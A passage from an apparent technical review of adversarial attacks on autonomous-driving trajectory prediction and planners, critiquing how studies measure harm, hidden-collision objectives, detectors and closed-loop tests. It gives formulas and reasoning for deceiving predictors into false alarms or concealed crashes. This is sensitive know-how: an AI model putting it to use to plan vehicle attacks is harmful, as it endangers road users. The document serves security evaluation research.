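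The distances to the target may be unreliable, though. Tan and colleagues report average errors without an attack of 0.013 metres for GRIP++ on Apolloscape and 0.450 metres for Trajectron++ on nuScenes, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 1.97 and 5.31 metres for the same models and datasets. An error of 1.3 centimetres over three seconds of city traffic isn't believable, so Tan and colleagues must have computed or scaled something differently. If the same difference affects the distances to the target, the attack missed by more than the table shows.

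The forecast also fell short of the target path when that path required a much higher speed than the car's history suggested, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the attacker would have to relax the physical limits to reach such targets. They leave it to future work to ensure that a car can drive the altered history and to choose targets that lead nearby vehicles into unsafe decisions. Causing unsafe decisions was their main argument for targeted attacks, so their experiment supports their claim of control over the forecast but doesn't yet show that this control is dangerous.

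They did test whether the attack still works when the driving is imprecise, by moving each position in the altered history by a random amount. The maximum was 2% of the average distance between positions, which is 10 centimetres for a car travelling at 10 metres per second with two positions per second. With this noise, the forecasts were on average 0.10 to 0.51 metres from the target, compared with 0.03 to 0.28 metres without it. The same noise on an unaltered history did not bring the forecast near the target. An attacker can therefore make small errors, but a human driver would still find it hard to stay within 10 centimetres of a computed path.

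The computing times are a bigger obstacle, because the traffic scene ends long before the attack is ready. With ten rounds of optimisation instead of 100, the attack took 4 to 39 seconds to compute and left the forecasts 0.08 to 0.36 metres from the target. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compute paths in advance and store them in a library. In 20 Apolloscape scenes, the attack still worked after they removed all but one of the other vehicles, which suggests that the surrounding traffic matters little. But they seem to have computed a new attack for each version of the scene, whereas an attacker with a library would have to reuse an old one.

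### Predicted collisions and hidden collisions

A target path is dangerous only if the attacker places it in the ego vehicle's way. The false-positive objective does this directly, by pulling the forecast towards the ego vehicle's future positions $e_k$. For a model that predicts $K$ paths, Schumann and colleagues give it as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \min_{k} \lVert p_k^{(j)} - e_k \rVert_2.$$

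For each predicted path, the formula takes the distance between the predicted car and the ego vehicle at the moment they are closest, then averages these distances over all paths. Unlike ADE, it depends on where the ego vehicle is at each moment.

It still doesn't quite measure collision, because it uses the distance between the cars' centres. Two cars level with each other in neighbouring lanes can be 3.7 metres apart and not touch, while two 4.5-metre cars in the same lane overlap at 4.4 metres. Moving a forecast from 40 metres away to 30 also improves the optimiser's score, although neither forecast would cause a planner to react.

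The false-negative objective reverses the roles. The attacker's real future should run into the ego vehicle while the forecast stays harmless, so the attack has to alter the future as well as the history. Write $\tilde{s}_k$ for the attacker's altered future, $\bar{p}_k$ for the average of the paths predicted from the altered history, and $\bar{p}_k^{\,0}$ for the average of those predicted from the original history. The objective is

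$$\min_{\delta}\ \Big( \min_{k} \lVert \tilde{s}_k - e_k \rVert_2 + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{p}_k - \bar{p}_k^{\,0} \rVert_2 \Big),$$

where $\delta$ now covers both the history and the future. The first term steers the real car towards a collision. The second, an idea that Schumann and colleagues take from Tan and colleagues, keeps the forecast where it would have been without an attack.

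The formula in the 2025 paper appears to contain a misprint. Its first term has the predicted position, with a leftover index for the predicted paths, where the formula above has $\tilde{s}_k$. As printed, the term would pull the forecast into the ego vehicle, so the forecast would show the collision that the attack is supposed to hide. The paper's explanation instead describes a real future steered toward a collision. The master's thesis by Hagenus, from which Schumann and colleagues developed the paper, also uses the altered real future in this term.

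### The left-turn experiment

Schumann and colleagues compared both collision objectives with ADE and FDE on Trajectron++. The recordings come from L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which drivers had to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle, either before or after it passed. The oncoming vehicle serves as the ego vehicle and always drives straight at a constant speed. The model receives 12 positions a tenth of a second apart and forecasts the next 1.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues started each forecast when the ego vehicle could only just stop before the junction, because a mistake at that moment might make a crash unavoidable.

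They altered the paths in three ways: by moving positions directly, by moving positions within Zhang and colleagues' statistical limits, and by changing the driver's inputs. With the third method, the attack could change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre at each step. All three kept the history close to the original by adding a penalty to the objective,

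$$-\ln(d_{\max} - d),$$

where $d$ is the displacement and $d_{\max}$ is 0.9 metres. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9. For most objectives, they ran the third method both with and without a similar penalty on sideways changes to the future. The false-negative attack has no such penalty, because its future has to leave the recorded path to cause a crash.

| Objective | What the attack alters | ADE (m) | Predicted paths that collide | Largest displacement in the history (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
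|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.115 | 1.5% | – | 0.5 |
| ADE | Positions | 4.045 | 0.7% | 0.77 | 53.4 |
| ADE | Positions, statistical limits | 3.073 | 0.7% | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| ADE | Inputs | 1.030 | 1.4% | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| ADE | Inputs, future protected | 0.250 | 2.1% | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| FDE | Inputs, future protected | 0.581 | 2.1% | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| False positive | Positions | 1.371 | 2.0% | 0.47 | 36.7 |
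| False positive | Inputs, future protected | 0.295 | 2.0% | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| False negative | Inputs | 0.123 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The displacements are averages over the scenes, as are the other figures. ADE always refers to the recorded future.

The paper describes the data as 1,024 left turns. According to the thesis, which contains the same results, the adversarial vehicle turns left in only 53 scenes and stands still in 973, because Schumann and colleagues kept only encounters in which the two vehicles were likely to interact. The averages therefore come mostly from cars waiting at a junction. That helps explain why the error without an attack is only 11.5 centimetres, and perhaps also why the attacks changed acceleration much more than curvature, since steering does not move a stationary car.

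Moving positions can produce such large errors because the displacement is concentrated in the last few positions. A waiting car that seems to move 0.77 metres in a tenth of a second appears to be travelling at 7.7 metres per second, although no car can reach that speed from rest so quickly. A forecast that continues at this speed is soon several metres off.

Zhang and colleagues' limits hardly helped, but the test was unfair because L-GAP includes crashes with extreme accelerations, which made the limits unusually loose.

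The attack on positions was the most successful in the table by ADE. But it cut the share of predicted paths that collide with the ego vehicle from 1.5% to 0.7%, so an attacker who used it to cause a false alarm would have made one less likely.

### Why the false-positive objective achieved so little

Attacks that aimed for a predicted collision raised the share of colliding paths from 1.5% to only about 2%, whether they altered positions or inputs. Under Zhang and colleagues' limits, the share stayed at or just below 1.5%. Attacks that targeted ADE and FDE, with drivable paths and a protected future, reached 2.1% without trying to cause a collision.

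Schumann and colleagues attribute the last result to the geometry of a left turn. An attack causes a large error by making the model predict a turn that is too sharp or too wide, and a wide enough turn keeps the predicted car clear of the oncoming vehicle. If the attack has to preserve the car's real future path, its errors are smaller, and the predicted turn is less likely to be wide enough. This explanation is plausible for turning cars, but they appear in only about 5% of the scenes.

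A simpler explanation for the weak result is that a collision was often impossible, since the forecast covers only 1.2 seconds and most of the cars start from rest. The objective still falls as the predicted car gets closer, so it can fall steadily without producing any overlap.

It is also hard to tell from a 2% rate how the ego vehicle would drive. With 100 predicted paths per scene, the rate could mean that all 100 paths collide in 2% of scenes and none collide in the rest, or that two paths collide in every scene. In the second case, the ego vehicle might brake in every scene or in none, depending on its planner.

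The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the false-positive objective. A longer forecast and moving vehicles would give that objective a better chance of success. Schumann and colleagues recommend varying the forecast length and testing more diverse traffic.

### How the hidden collisions came about

The false-negative attack did much better by its own measure. When it altered the driver's inputs, 72% of the real futures ended in a collision with the ego vehicle. The largest displacement in the history averaged 7 centimetres, or 5 centimetres with a looser limit on movement along the path. The forecasts hardly changed, with an ADE of 0.123 metres under the standard limit and 0.105 under the looser one, compared with 0.115 without an attack. A benchmark that compares forecasts with the recording would therefore not reveal a problem.

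Schumann and colleagues call the attack remarkably successful at deceiving the model. But the second term of the objective is already zero if the attacker leaves the history unchanged, because the forecast then doesn't change either. The objective doesn't reward misleading the model any further. From an unaltered history, the model usually forecasts that a car waiting at a junction will keep waiting. If the driver then pulls out, the forecast is wrong, but it would be wrong about any driver who pulled out at that moment.

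The few centimetres of movement in the history may therefore do little more than give the car a head start. The paper includes no control that keeps the recorded history and alters only the future. If the collision rate stayed near 72% in that test, it would mean the altered history adds almost nothing.

The thesis also doesn't give the collision rate for the recorded futures. That rate was probably low, since the forecasts without an attack were close to the recorded paths and only 1.5% of them collided. But it is puzzling that 71% of the futures across the dataset collided under the attack with Zhang and colleagues' limits, when the same attack left the future unchanged in the thesis's worked example. The example shows a turning car and may be unusual, but the collision rate for the recorded futures would show whether the attack caused the collisions.

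The 72% isn't the share of crashes that would happen on the road either, because the recorded oncoming vehicle never brakes. A real ego vehicle might see the waiting car start to move and respond.

How much an accurate forecast would help depends on the ego vehicle's speed. In the simulator, the vehicle started 90, 120 or 150 metres from the junction with four, five or six seconds to go, which implies speeds of 15 to 37.5 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, it covers 18 metres during the forecast and needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so an accurate forecast could prevent the crash. At 25 metres per second, it covers 30 metres but needs 39 to stop, so it would crash even with a perfect forecast.

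These figures also seem to conflict with the aim of starting each forecast when the ego vehicle could still stop before the junction. Only in the two slowest of the nine combinations of distance and time could it both stop in time by braking at 8 m/s² and reach the junction within 1.2 seconds if it didn't brake. Schumann and colleagues don't report how many of the hidden collisions an undeceived car would have avoided, so readers can't tell how many the false forecast caused.

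These results cover one model at one simulated junction. According to the thesis, training on L-GAP together with the much larger nuScenes dataset also made the model less accurate in ordinary driving. A later version of the study adds a second prediction model.

### Whether a driver willing to crash needs to deceive

A driver who is willing to crash can swerve into the ego vehicle or pull out in front of it. If this leaves the ego vehicle too little time to brake, neither its forecast nor any deception affects the outcome. Most of the collisions in the left-turn experiment may be of this kind.

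Deception matters when the manoeuvre takes longer than the ego vehicle needs to react. For example, the ego vehicle recognised the hidden lane change 2.5 seconds late. At 10 metres per second, a car can stop in well under 2 seconds with firm braking, so an undisguised lane change would have left plenty of room to avoid a crash. Hiding it therefore helped the attacker. A better test of false-negative attacks would be to drive the same collision course with and without the altered history and measure how much later the ego vehicle recognises it when the history is altered.

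An attacker may also want the crash to look like an accident, which is a reason to drive normally but doesn't require an optimised path. A driver who edges forward at a junction and then misjudges a gap looks far less suspicious than one who swerves across a lane.

The objective may be more useful for testing than for describing attackers, because a careless driver could make the same manoeuvres without meaning harm. It is used to find drivable manoeuvres that the model fails to predict and that end in a collision. If a model gave even a small probability to a waiting car pulling out, a planner could slow down slightly before the junction. The planner couldn't stop for every waiting car, so some of these collisions would remain possible however good the forecasts became.

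### Whether detectors would notice

Zhang and colleagues' acceleration detector would probably flag a path that requires more than 50 m/s², but a false-negative attack is much harder to spot. The average acceleration in the altered histories was about 0.85 m/s², compared with 0.51 m/s² in the originals, and both are gentle. A displacement of 5 to 7 centimetres could also fall within the ego vehicle's measurement error.

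The attack might still be detected. The limits allow acceleration to jump from one extreme to the other within a tenth of a second, and an average doesn't show how often this happens. Even slight movement might be a useful warning if the car is supposed to be standing still.

Tan and colleagues also noticed that small random noise changed the forecasts for unaltered histories much more than those for altered ones. Software could therefore add noise to a history and treat an unusually stable forecast as a possible sign of an attack. This might catch an attack that forces the forecast towards a false path, but it seems less promising against a false-negative attack, which leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

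None of the three papers tests its attack against a detector. Schumann and colleagues recommend a detector as future work, along with retraining on altered paths and randomised smoothing. Smoothing may not help much here, since averaging forecasts over noisy copies of a waiting car's history would still give a forecast in which the car waits.

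## Simulations that include the planner

A false forecast matters only if it changes how the ego vehicle drives, so the test must include a planner. The test program passes the forecast to the planner, moves a simulated ego vehicle along the resulting plan, and counts collisions, hard braking and departures from the road. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues likewise argue that an attack can fool one component without harming the whole system.

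### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle makes one plan and follows it to the end, while in a closed-loop test it replans as the scene unfolds.

An open-loop test tends to exaggerate the effect of a brief prediction error because the car follows one plan throughout. For example, a single false forecast of a cut-in might make the planner of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s brake at 4 m/s². In an open-loop test with a six-second plan, the car stops after 2.5 seconds and may stand still for the rest of the test. In a closed-loop test with a new plan every half-second, the car has only slowed to 8 m/s when a correct forecast arrives, and it speeds up again. A closed-loop test can also reveal harm that an open-loop test misses, because each plan starts where the last one left the car and repeated small errors can add up.

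In either kind of test, the other road users may replay their recorded paths. If the ego vehicle stops as above and a car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, the replayed car drives into it after 3.25 seconds. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would stop with 10 metres to spare.

### The fake lane change

Zhang and colleagues' fake lane change is the best-known example of a false forecast affecting a plan. The average deviation was 1.27 metres, below their half-lane threshold. The scene comes from Apolloscape and the forecasts from GRIP++. The attack lasts three seconds and maximises the deviation to the left, where the ego vehicle is, while keeping the adversarial vehicle within 0.5 metres of its recorded path. The forecasts at the first three time steps show the adversarial vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path.

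Zhang and colleagues inferred the response in this scene from the planning logic of systems such as Apollo, rather than simulating it. They reasoned that the ego vehicle would try to stop before the point where the paths cross, which would require braking at 12 m/s², above the software's limit for normal driving. The figure therefore measures how urgent the false conflict looked, not how hard the car would have braked. It also applies only if the ego vehicle yields. Apollo's planner can instead have the vehicle pass ahead of a predicted conflict, which may be easier when the other car is alongside.

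Retraining the model to resist the attack cut the deviation by only 28% but halved the required braking, from 12 to 6 m/s². Small changes in the distance to the crossing point have a large effect on required braking. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 4.2 metres to stop at 12 m/s² and 8.3 metres at 6 m/s², so moving the crossing point about 4 metres farther away would account for the whole improvement at that speed. Braking at 6 m/s² is still dangerous. The three false forecasts are half a second apart, so they could keep the car braking for 1.5 seconds, which would slow it by 9 m/s (32 km/h).

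Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a fake lane change on Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Apollo's own prediction model, a recurrent neural network, takes two seconds of history at ten positions per second. It forecast a lane change that did not happen, and the simulated ego vehicle braked. The paper's appendix mentions only "a brake", while the project page, *Prediction-ADV* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), calls it a hard brake. Neither gives the deceleration, the speed, the number of attempts or the result of a run in which the adversarial vehicle drove normally. The simulation shows that a complete driving system can react to this kind of deception, but not how often it does so or how hard it brakes.

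Two further cases are based on planning logic alone. In the hidden lane change, the average deviation to the right rose from 0.61 metres without the attack to 1.22 metres with it. In the fake braking by a car ahead, the average deviation to the rear rose from 0.22 to 2.99 metres. The fake braking has by far the largest error of the three cases, but Zhang and colleagues expect it to cause anything from a drop in speed to a collision, depending on the gap between the cars. Both lane-change cases have errors below their threshold but could be at least as dangerous.

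### Collisions with two planners

Cao and colleagues ran a larger test on nuScenes with two planners. The rule-based planner, taken from earlier work on generating accident scenarios, keeps the car near the centre of its lane. The second planner samples a grid of possible paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the car's motion over a short horizon. Cao and colleagues wrote the second planner because the rule-based one considers too few paths to avoid oncoming traffic.

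In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle followed a single six-second plan. In the closed-loop test, it replanned every half-second, and the attack had to distort six consecutive forecasts. All other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

| Outcome under attack | Rule-based planner | MPC planner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, open-loop | 26 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Collision, closed-loop | 12 of 150 | 7 of 150 |
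| Off the road, open-loop | – | 43 of 150 |
| Off the road, closed-loop | – | 23 of 150 |

The MPC planner had fewer collisions than the rule-based planner, but it drove off the road in more than a quarter of the open-loop scenes. The rule-based planner's design prevents it from leaving the road. If no scene involved both a collision and leaving the road, one or the other happened in 53 scenes with the MPC planner and 26 with the rule-based planner. The ranking of the planners therefore depends on whether leaving the road counts as harm.

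The attack was not designed to cause any of these outcomes. Cao and colleagues write that their method allows objectives that target particular dangers, but the only attack objective in their appendix is the average distance between the forecast and the recorded future (ADE). Another term discourages the adversarial vehicle from coming close to others. Any collision the attack caused was therefore a side effect of making the forecast wrong.

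It is unclear how many collisions the attack caused, because Cao and colleagues don't report how the planners did without an attack. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) found that four recent planners caused collisions in 1% to 11% of scenes without an attack. Those rates would produce between 1 and 17 collisions in 150 scenes, a range that includes every collision count in the table except the 26. The two studies used different planners and recordings, so this doesn't show that the attack had no effect, but without a baseline, the 7 closed-loop collisions are hardly evidence that it had one. The off-road results need a baseline even more, since a planner that leaves the road in 43 scenes may have trouble staying on it even without an attack.

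The replayed traffic adds to the uncertainty because replayed cars cannot brake to avoid a collision. In one of the two collisions that Cao and colleagues illustrate, the false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and another car hits it from behind. Some of these rear-end collisions would not happen on the road. Cao and colleagues don't say how many of the collisions were rear-end.

The drop from 26 to 12 collisions, and from 10 to 7, fits the expectation that replanning corrects brief errors. But the closed-loop attack also had to mislead six forecasts in a row, which is harder. Isolating the effect of replanning would require running the same altered paths with and without it. Cao and colleagues also describe the scenes as a subset of the nuScenes validation scenes, although nuScenes has exactly 150 validation scenes. If they did select scenes, the counts may not represent nuScenes traffic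 as a whole.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Simulation results for one planner may not hold for another. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) tried to account for planning without choosing a planner. Their metrics give more weight to errors about the vehicles that matter most to the ego vehicle's plan.

They start with a planning cost, a function that is low for good plans and high for bad ones. Planners with quite different search methods can minimise the same cost, so it doesn't commit the metric to any of them. For nuScenes, the cost $c$ is a weighted sum of six terms:

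- the distance from the centre of the lane
- the angle between the car and the lane
- the distance from the goal
- how close the nearest road user is now
- how hard the car accelerates and steers
- how close other road users are expected to come in the next three seconds, according to the forecasts

Ivanovic and Pavone then learn the weights of the six terms from 128 recorded scenes with human drivers. Their method, inverse optimal control, finds the weights that make the human's driving look like a good solution. They assume only that no small change would have improved the driver's path, not that the path was the best overall.

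Next, they compute the gradient of the cost with respect to each predicted position. The size of the gradient for vehicle $a$, written $g_a$, is the planning sensitivity, and it measures how much the cost would change if the forecast for that vehicle moved slightly. Finally, they multiply each vehicle's prediction error by a weight that grows with its sensitivity and average over all $n$ vehicles. One version of the weighted ADE is

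$$\mathrm{ADE}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{a} \left( 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_b g_b} \right) \mathrm{ADE}_a.$$

Suppose three vehicles have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the forecast is off by 2 metres for one of them and by 0.5 metres for the other two. Plain ADE is 1 metre whichever vehicle has the large error. Weighted ADE is 1.57 metres if the most important vehicle has it and 1.19 metres if the least important one does. Harmless errors still count because of the 1 in the formula.

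The sensitivity is computed from the forecast, which is a problem when the forecast hides a collision. Ivanovic and Pavone's head-on example uses the weight $1 + \max(0,\, g - 0.57)$, where $g$ is the sensitivity of the forecast and 0.57 is that of the correct one. The weight is 1.33 for the forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path and 1 for the one that veers away. (They report a difference of 25%, but their formula gives 33%.) A forecast that makes an oncoming vehicle look harmless therefore gets no extra weight, although it could be the more dangerous mistake.

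The forecasts also play a small part in the learned cost function. The weight on current closeness to other road users is 11.9, while the weight on predicted closeness is 0.24. Ivanovic and Pavone checked the cost function by using it to reconstruct how the human drivers drove. Adding the forecast term reduced the average largest error in each scene by only about 4 centimetres along each axis, from 0.63 to 0.59 metres and from 0.70 to 0.66 metres. One likely reason is that ordinary recordings contain few situations in which a driver's plan depends on a precise forecast, whereas an attacker would look for such situations.

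According to the abstract, the metrics estimate closed-loop performance better than existing ones. The experiments show that they identify vehicles that make the ego vehicle slow down, turn or stop, and that distance is a poor substitute because the nearest road users are often pedestrians on the pavement. But Ivanovic and Pavone did not compare the weighted scores with how well a car drove. Da and colleagues made that comparison for plain ADE and found only a weak relation. The weighted metrics need the same test before anyone can treat them as a measure of danger.

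Under Cao and colleagues' attack, the plain and weighted errors rose as follows:

| Model | ADE | Weighted ADE | FDE | Weighted FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 85% | 49% | 51% | 38% |
| AgentFormer without map | 73% | 53% | 25% | 57% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 70% | 49% | 109% | 37% |
| Trajectron++ without map | 70% | 40% | 87% | 33% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the weighted error grew less than the plain error. The exception is FDE for AgentFormer without a map, where the weighted error grew more than twice as much. An attack that maximises only distance can therefore still produce errors that matter to the plan.

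The weighted values are hard to interpret. With the formula above, a weighted score must be between one and two times the plain score for the same vehicles. But without an attack, AgentFormer's weighted ADE was 1.38 metres, below its plain ADE of 1.83 metres, and its weighted off-road rate was 22.8%, almost five times its plain rate of 4.7%. Cao and colleagues must have used a different weighting or averaged over different vehicles, but they don't give their formula.

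#### Planning sensitivity as an attack objective

Ivanovic and Pavone point out that their cost is differentiable, so projected gradient descent could in principle maximise the weighted error or the sensitivity. Neither is a very good attack objective. The weighted error still rises when a harmless error grows, so the optimiser could keep pushing the forecast away from the ego vehicle.

Sensitivity has a different flaw. Ivanovic and Pavone model the cost of being close to another vehicle as a Gaussian bump. For a distance $d$ and a bump of width $\sigma$, the cost and the size of its slope are

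$$\varphi(d) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad |\varphi'(d)| = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The slope is almost zero when the vehicles are far apart, largest at $d = \sigma$, and zero again at $d = 0$. An attacker who maximised sensitivity would place the predicted vehicle beside the ego vehicle's path rather than on it. An attacker who wanted to cause a false alarm would do better to maximise the cost itself, which is highest when the predicted vehicle is on the path.

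A measure that also covers hidden collisions is regret, the extra cost that the ego vehicle incurs by planning for the wrong future. Let $F$ be the forecast, $S$ the actual future, $u(F)$ the plan that the planner chooses if it expects $F$, and $C(u, S)$ the cost of plan $u$ when $S$ happens. Then

$$\mathrm{regret} = C\big(u(F), S\big) - C\big(u(S), S\big).$$

Regret is zero if a forecast error, however large, leaves the plan unchanged. It is positive if the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily or fails to brake for a real cut-in, provided the planner would have done better with the correct forecast. But computing $u(F)$ requires a particular planner, which Ivanovic and Pavone wanted to avoid. They raise the same objection to an older metric, the planning KL divergence, which measures how much a neural planner's plan changes when it receives a detector's output instead of the true positions.

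### Objectives based on the ego vehicle's behaviour

Researchers who test complete driving systems usually include a planner and base the objective on what the ego vehicle does. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches for changes in other vehicles' driving that make a lidar-based system fail. Its objective sums several terms, which increase when the ego vehicle's plan collides with another road user, breaks traffic rules or makes the ride uncomfortable. The sum also includes an imitation term, which measures how far the plan departs from what the human driver did in the recording.

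The collision cost measures harm directly, but the imitation cost has much the same weakness as ADE. A plan can differ from the human's by several metres because the car chose another safe lane. Since the objective is a sum of costs, a high score may also reflect an uncomfortable ride rather than a crash.

The search treats the driving system as a black box. In each round, it works like this:

1. The program changes the adversarial vehicle's acceleration and steering over time, and optionally its starting position, heading and speed.
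2. A bicycle model turns these inputs into a path, which the program replaces with the closest one from a prepared set of feasible paths.
3. A simulator removes the vehicle from the recorded lidar data and inserts it at its new positions, including the shadow it casts on whatever is behind it.
4. The driving system processes the new data and produces a plan.
5. The program scores the plan and uses all the scores so far to choose the next change.

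After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the path with the highest score. Wang, Pun and colleagues report more than 4,000 such scenarios, in which up to five vehicles change their behaviour. They say training on these scenarios made the driving systems safer. In one example, a change in how a nearby bus drives causes the ego vehicle to hit a pedestrian crossing the road.

The method doesn't need gradients, so it works even when the planner makes abrupt choices such as yielding or overtaking. It also tests every stage of the system, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. A moving bus can cause a prediction error, but it can also hide a pedestrian from the lidar, in which case no forecast could have helped. The simulated lidar data follow the ego vehicle's recorded path, so, as in an open-loop test, the system's plan doesn't affect the data it receives next.

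More recent work uses similar objectives to generate dangerous traffic for testing. *Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set the weights of several loss terms based on a description of the scene. These include terms for collisions, sideways distance, turning rate and time to collision (how long until two vehicles would crash if neither changed course). A generative model trained on real traffic produces the paths. The method builds on STRIVE, an earlier generator that Cao and colleagues criticise for producing unlikely behaviour, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road to hit the ego vehicle. A collision objective encourages such behaviour unless the constraints rule it out, because a head-on crash scores well whether or not the ego vehicle's forecasts were accurate.

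### Behaviour-level losses for end-to-end planners

Bouzidi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between error-based and behaviour-based objectives, though they use a different kind of attack. They target end-to-end planners by altering the image from the front camera. The changes are almost invisible, but making them requires access to the camera feed and the planner's parameters, so a driver in a nearby car could not carry out the attack.

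The four planners, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS, work in a similar way. Each has a fixed set of candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle, up to 16,384 in the largest version. A neural network scores the candidates using the camera images, and the planner returns the one with the highest score. The choice of a single winner has no useful gradient. During the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace it with an average of all candidates $\tau_v$, weighted by their scores $\ell_v$:

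$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_w e^{\beta \ell_w}}\, \tau_v.$$

As $\beta$ increases, this average approaches the winning candidate. Using the average lets the attack compute how each pixel affects the planned path, while the test still uses the real choice.

Their objective has three parts. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the forward and sideways coordinates of the planned path at step $t$, the first two are

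$$L_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|, \qquad L_{\text{edge}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are fixed weights. The forward loss makes the car drive on without swerving, so that it runs into whatever is ahead. The edge loss pushes it sideways, off the road or into the wrong lane. A third loss rewards slow progress and sudden changes in speed, which amounts to abrupt braking. None of the three contains the position of another vehicle or of the road's edge. They are still proxies for harm, but they describe the ego vehicle's motion and not an error in a forecast.

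Bouzidi and colleagues compared this objective with two that maximise the planner's own training error. All the attacks had to stay within the same limits on the image. The share of scenes with a collision that was the ego vehicle's fault was:

| Planner | No attack | Standard training loss | Denoising loss | Behaviour-level losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
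| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

The behaviour-level losses caused the most collisions with every planner. The contrast was sharpest for GTRS-Dense, where maximising the training error had practically no effect on collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues also compared the gradients of two of the attacks with the gradient of a separate collision loss, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In two drives, the behaviour-level losses scored 0.35 and 0.50, and the denoising loss scored −0.02 and −0.07. Maximising the denoising error therefore changes the image in ways that have almost nothing to do with causing a crash.

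The three losses also interfere with one another. In a smaller test by Bouzidi and colleagues, the collision rate for GTRS-Dense was 49% with all three losses, 18% without the forward loss, and 57% without the braking loss. The braking loss presumably lowers the rate because a car that brakes is less likely to hit the one in front. An attacker who wants only collisions would do better to drop the braking loss against this planner, but one who wants the ego vehicle to be hit from behind would need it.

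These collision rates do not apply to an attacker who can only drive, because the camera attack can slightly change every pixel of an image, while a driver on Apolloscape controls 12 coordinates. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated a single printed pattern by pasting it digitally onto nearby vehicles in the recordings. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for a random pattern, and had much less effect on two of the other planners. The four planners also return their chosen trajectory without a safety check, unlike the system Waymo describes.

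The advantage of behaviour-level losses over error-based ones may carry over to an attacker who drives a vehicle, since the losses aren't specific to cameras. A researcher could use them to optimise the adversarial vehicle's acceleration and steering instead of pixels, and either simulate the sensor data or give the planner the vehicle's positions directly.

### What a planner costs the attacker and the tester

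Evaluating an objective based on the ego vehicle's behaviour requires running a planner. A company testing its own car has one, but an attacker would need a copy of the victim's planner as well as its prediction model, or would have to rely on the attack transferring from another planner. Cao and colleagues' results give little reason to expect such transfer, because their two planners reacted very differently to the same kind of attack.

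The search also takes much longer. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attack tries 1,000 candidate paths, ten in each of 100 rounds. If every trial were a six-second closed-loop simulation with a new plan each half-second, the search would need 12,000 plans per scene. At 100 milliseconds per plan, the upper end of what Fan and colleagues report for Apollo, planning would take 20 minutes per scene and 50 hours for 150 scenes, not counting forecasts or simulated sensor data. A tester can wait that long, but an attacker would have to compute the path long before meeting the victim.

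A compromise is to search with an objective that is fast to compute and use the planner only to check the results. Cao and colleagues did this with ADE. The distance between the predicted path and the ego vehicle's planned path would be a better objective, because it reflects a possible conflict. Such a search would still miss attacks that exploit a peculiarity of the planner, such as a tendency to swerve off the road to avoid a vehicle that is only predicted to come close.

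### Separating a bad forecast from an unavoidable crash

A collision in simulation can have causes other than a failure of the prediction model. The adversarial vehicle may have made the crash unavoidable, the planner may have responded badly to a reasonable forecast, or a replayed car may have driven into an ego vehicle that did nothing wrong. This problem becomes more serious as the objective rewards collisions more directly, because ramming the ego vehicle is an easy way to score highly.

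Wang, Pun and colleagues partly solve this problem by excluding every adversarial path that would hit another road user or the ego vehicle on its recorded path. The ego vehicle could therefore always have avoided the adversarial vehicle by driving as the human driver did. However, this method doesn't guarantee that a careful driver would have known in time to take that path, and it doesn't identify the component at fault.

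Rerunning the scene with one thing changed would narrow down the cause:

| What changes in the rerun | The ego vehicle still crashes | The crash disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The planner receives the other vehicles' actual future paths | The crash was unavoidable, or the planner failed | The forecast contributed |
| The adversarial vehicle makes the same final manoeuvre after its original history | The altered history was unnecessary | The altered history contributed |
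| A different planner receives the same forecasts | The cause is probably not specific to the first planner | The first planner contributed |

If a crash disappears when the simulation is rerun with the planner given the actual future, a better forecast would have helped, but it may not have been possible. For example, when a driver suddenly pulls out of a side road, a planner given this information three seconds ahead would avoid the crash, but no model could have predicted the driver's move.

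False alarms are easier to attribute to the predictor. In Zhang and colleagues' fake lane change, the adversarial vehicle continues straight ahead, so a planner with the correct forecast has no reason to brake for it. The planner may still be partly at fault. If it waited for a second forecast before braking hard, it would resist brief deceptions but react later to real cut-ins. In this attack, three consecutive forecasts were wrong, so waiting for a second would not have been enough.

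Cao and colleagues ran two planners on the same number of scenes but don't report how many scenes ended in a collision with both. They could have made this part of the comparison between planners with their existing results.

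## Physical tests and attacks through the sensors

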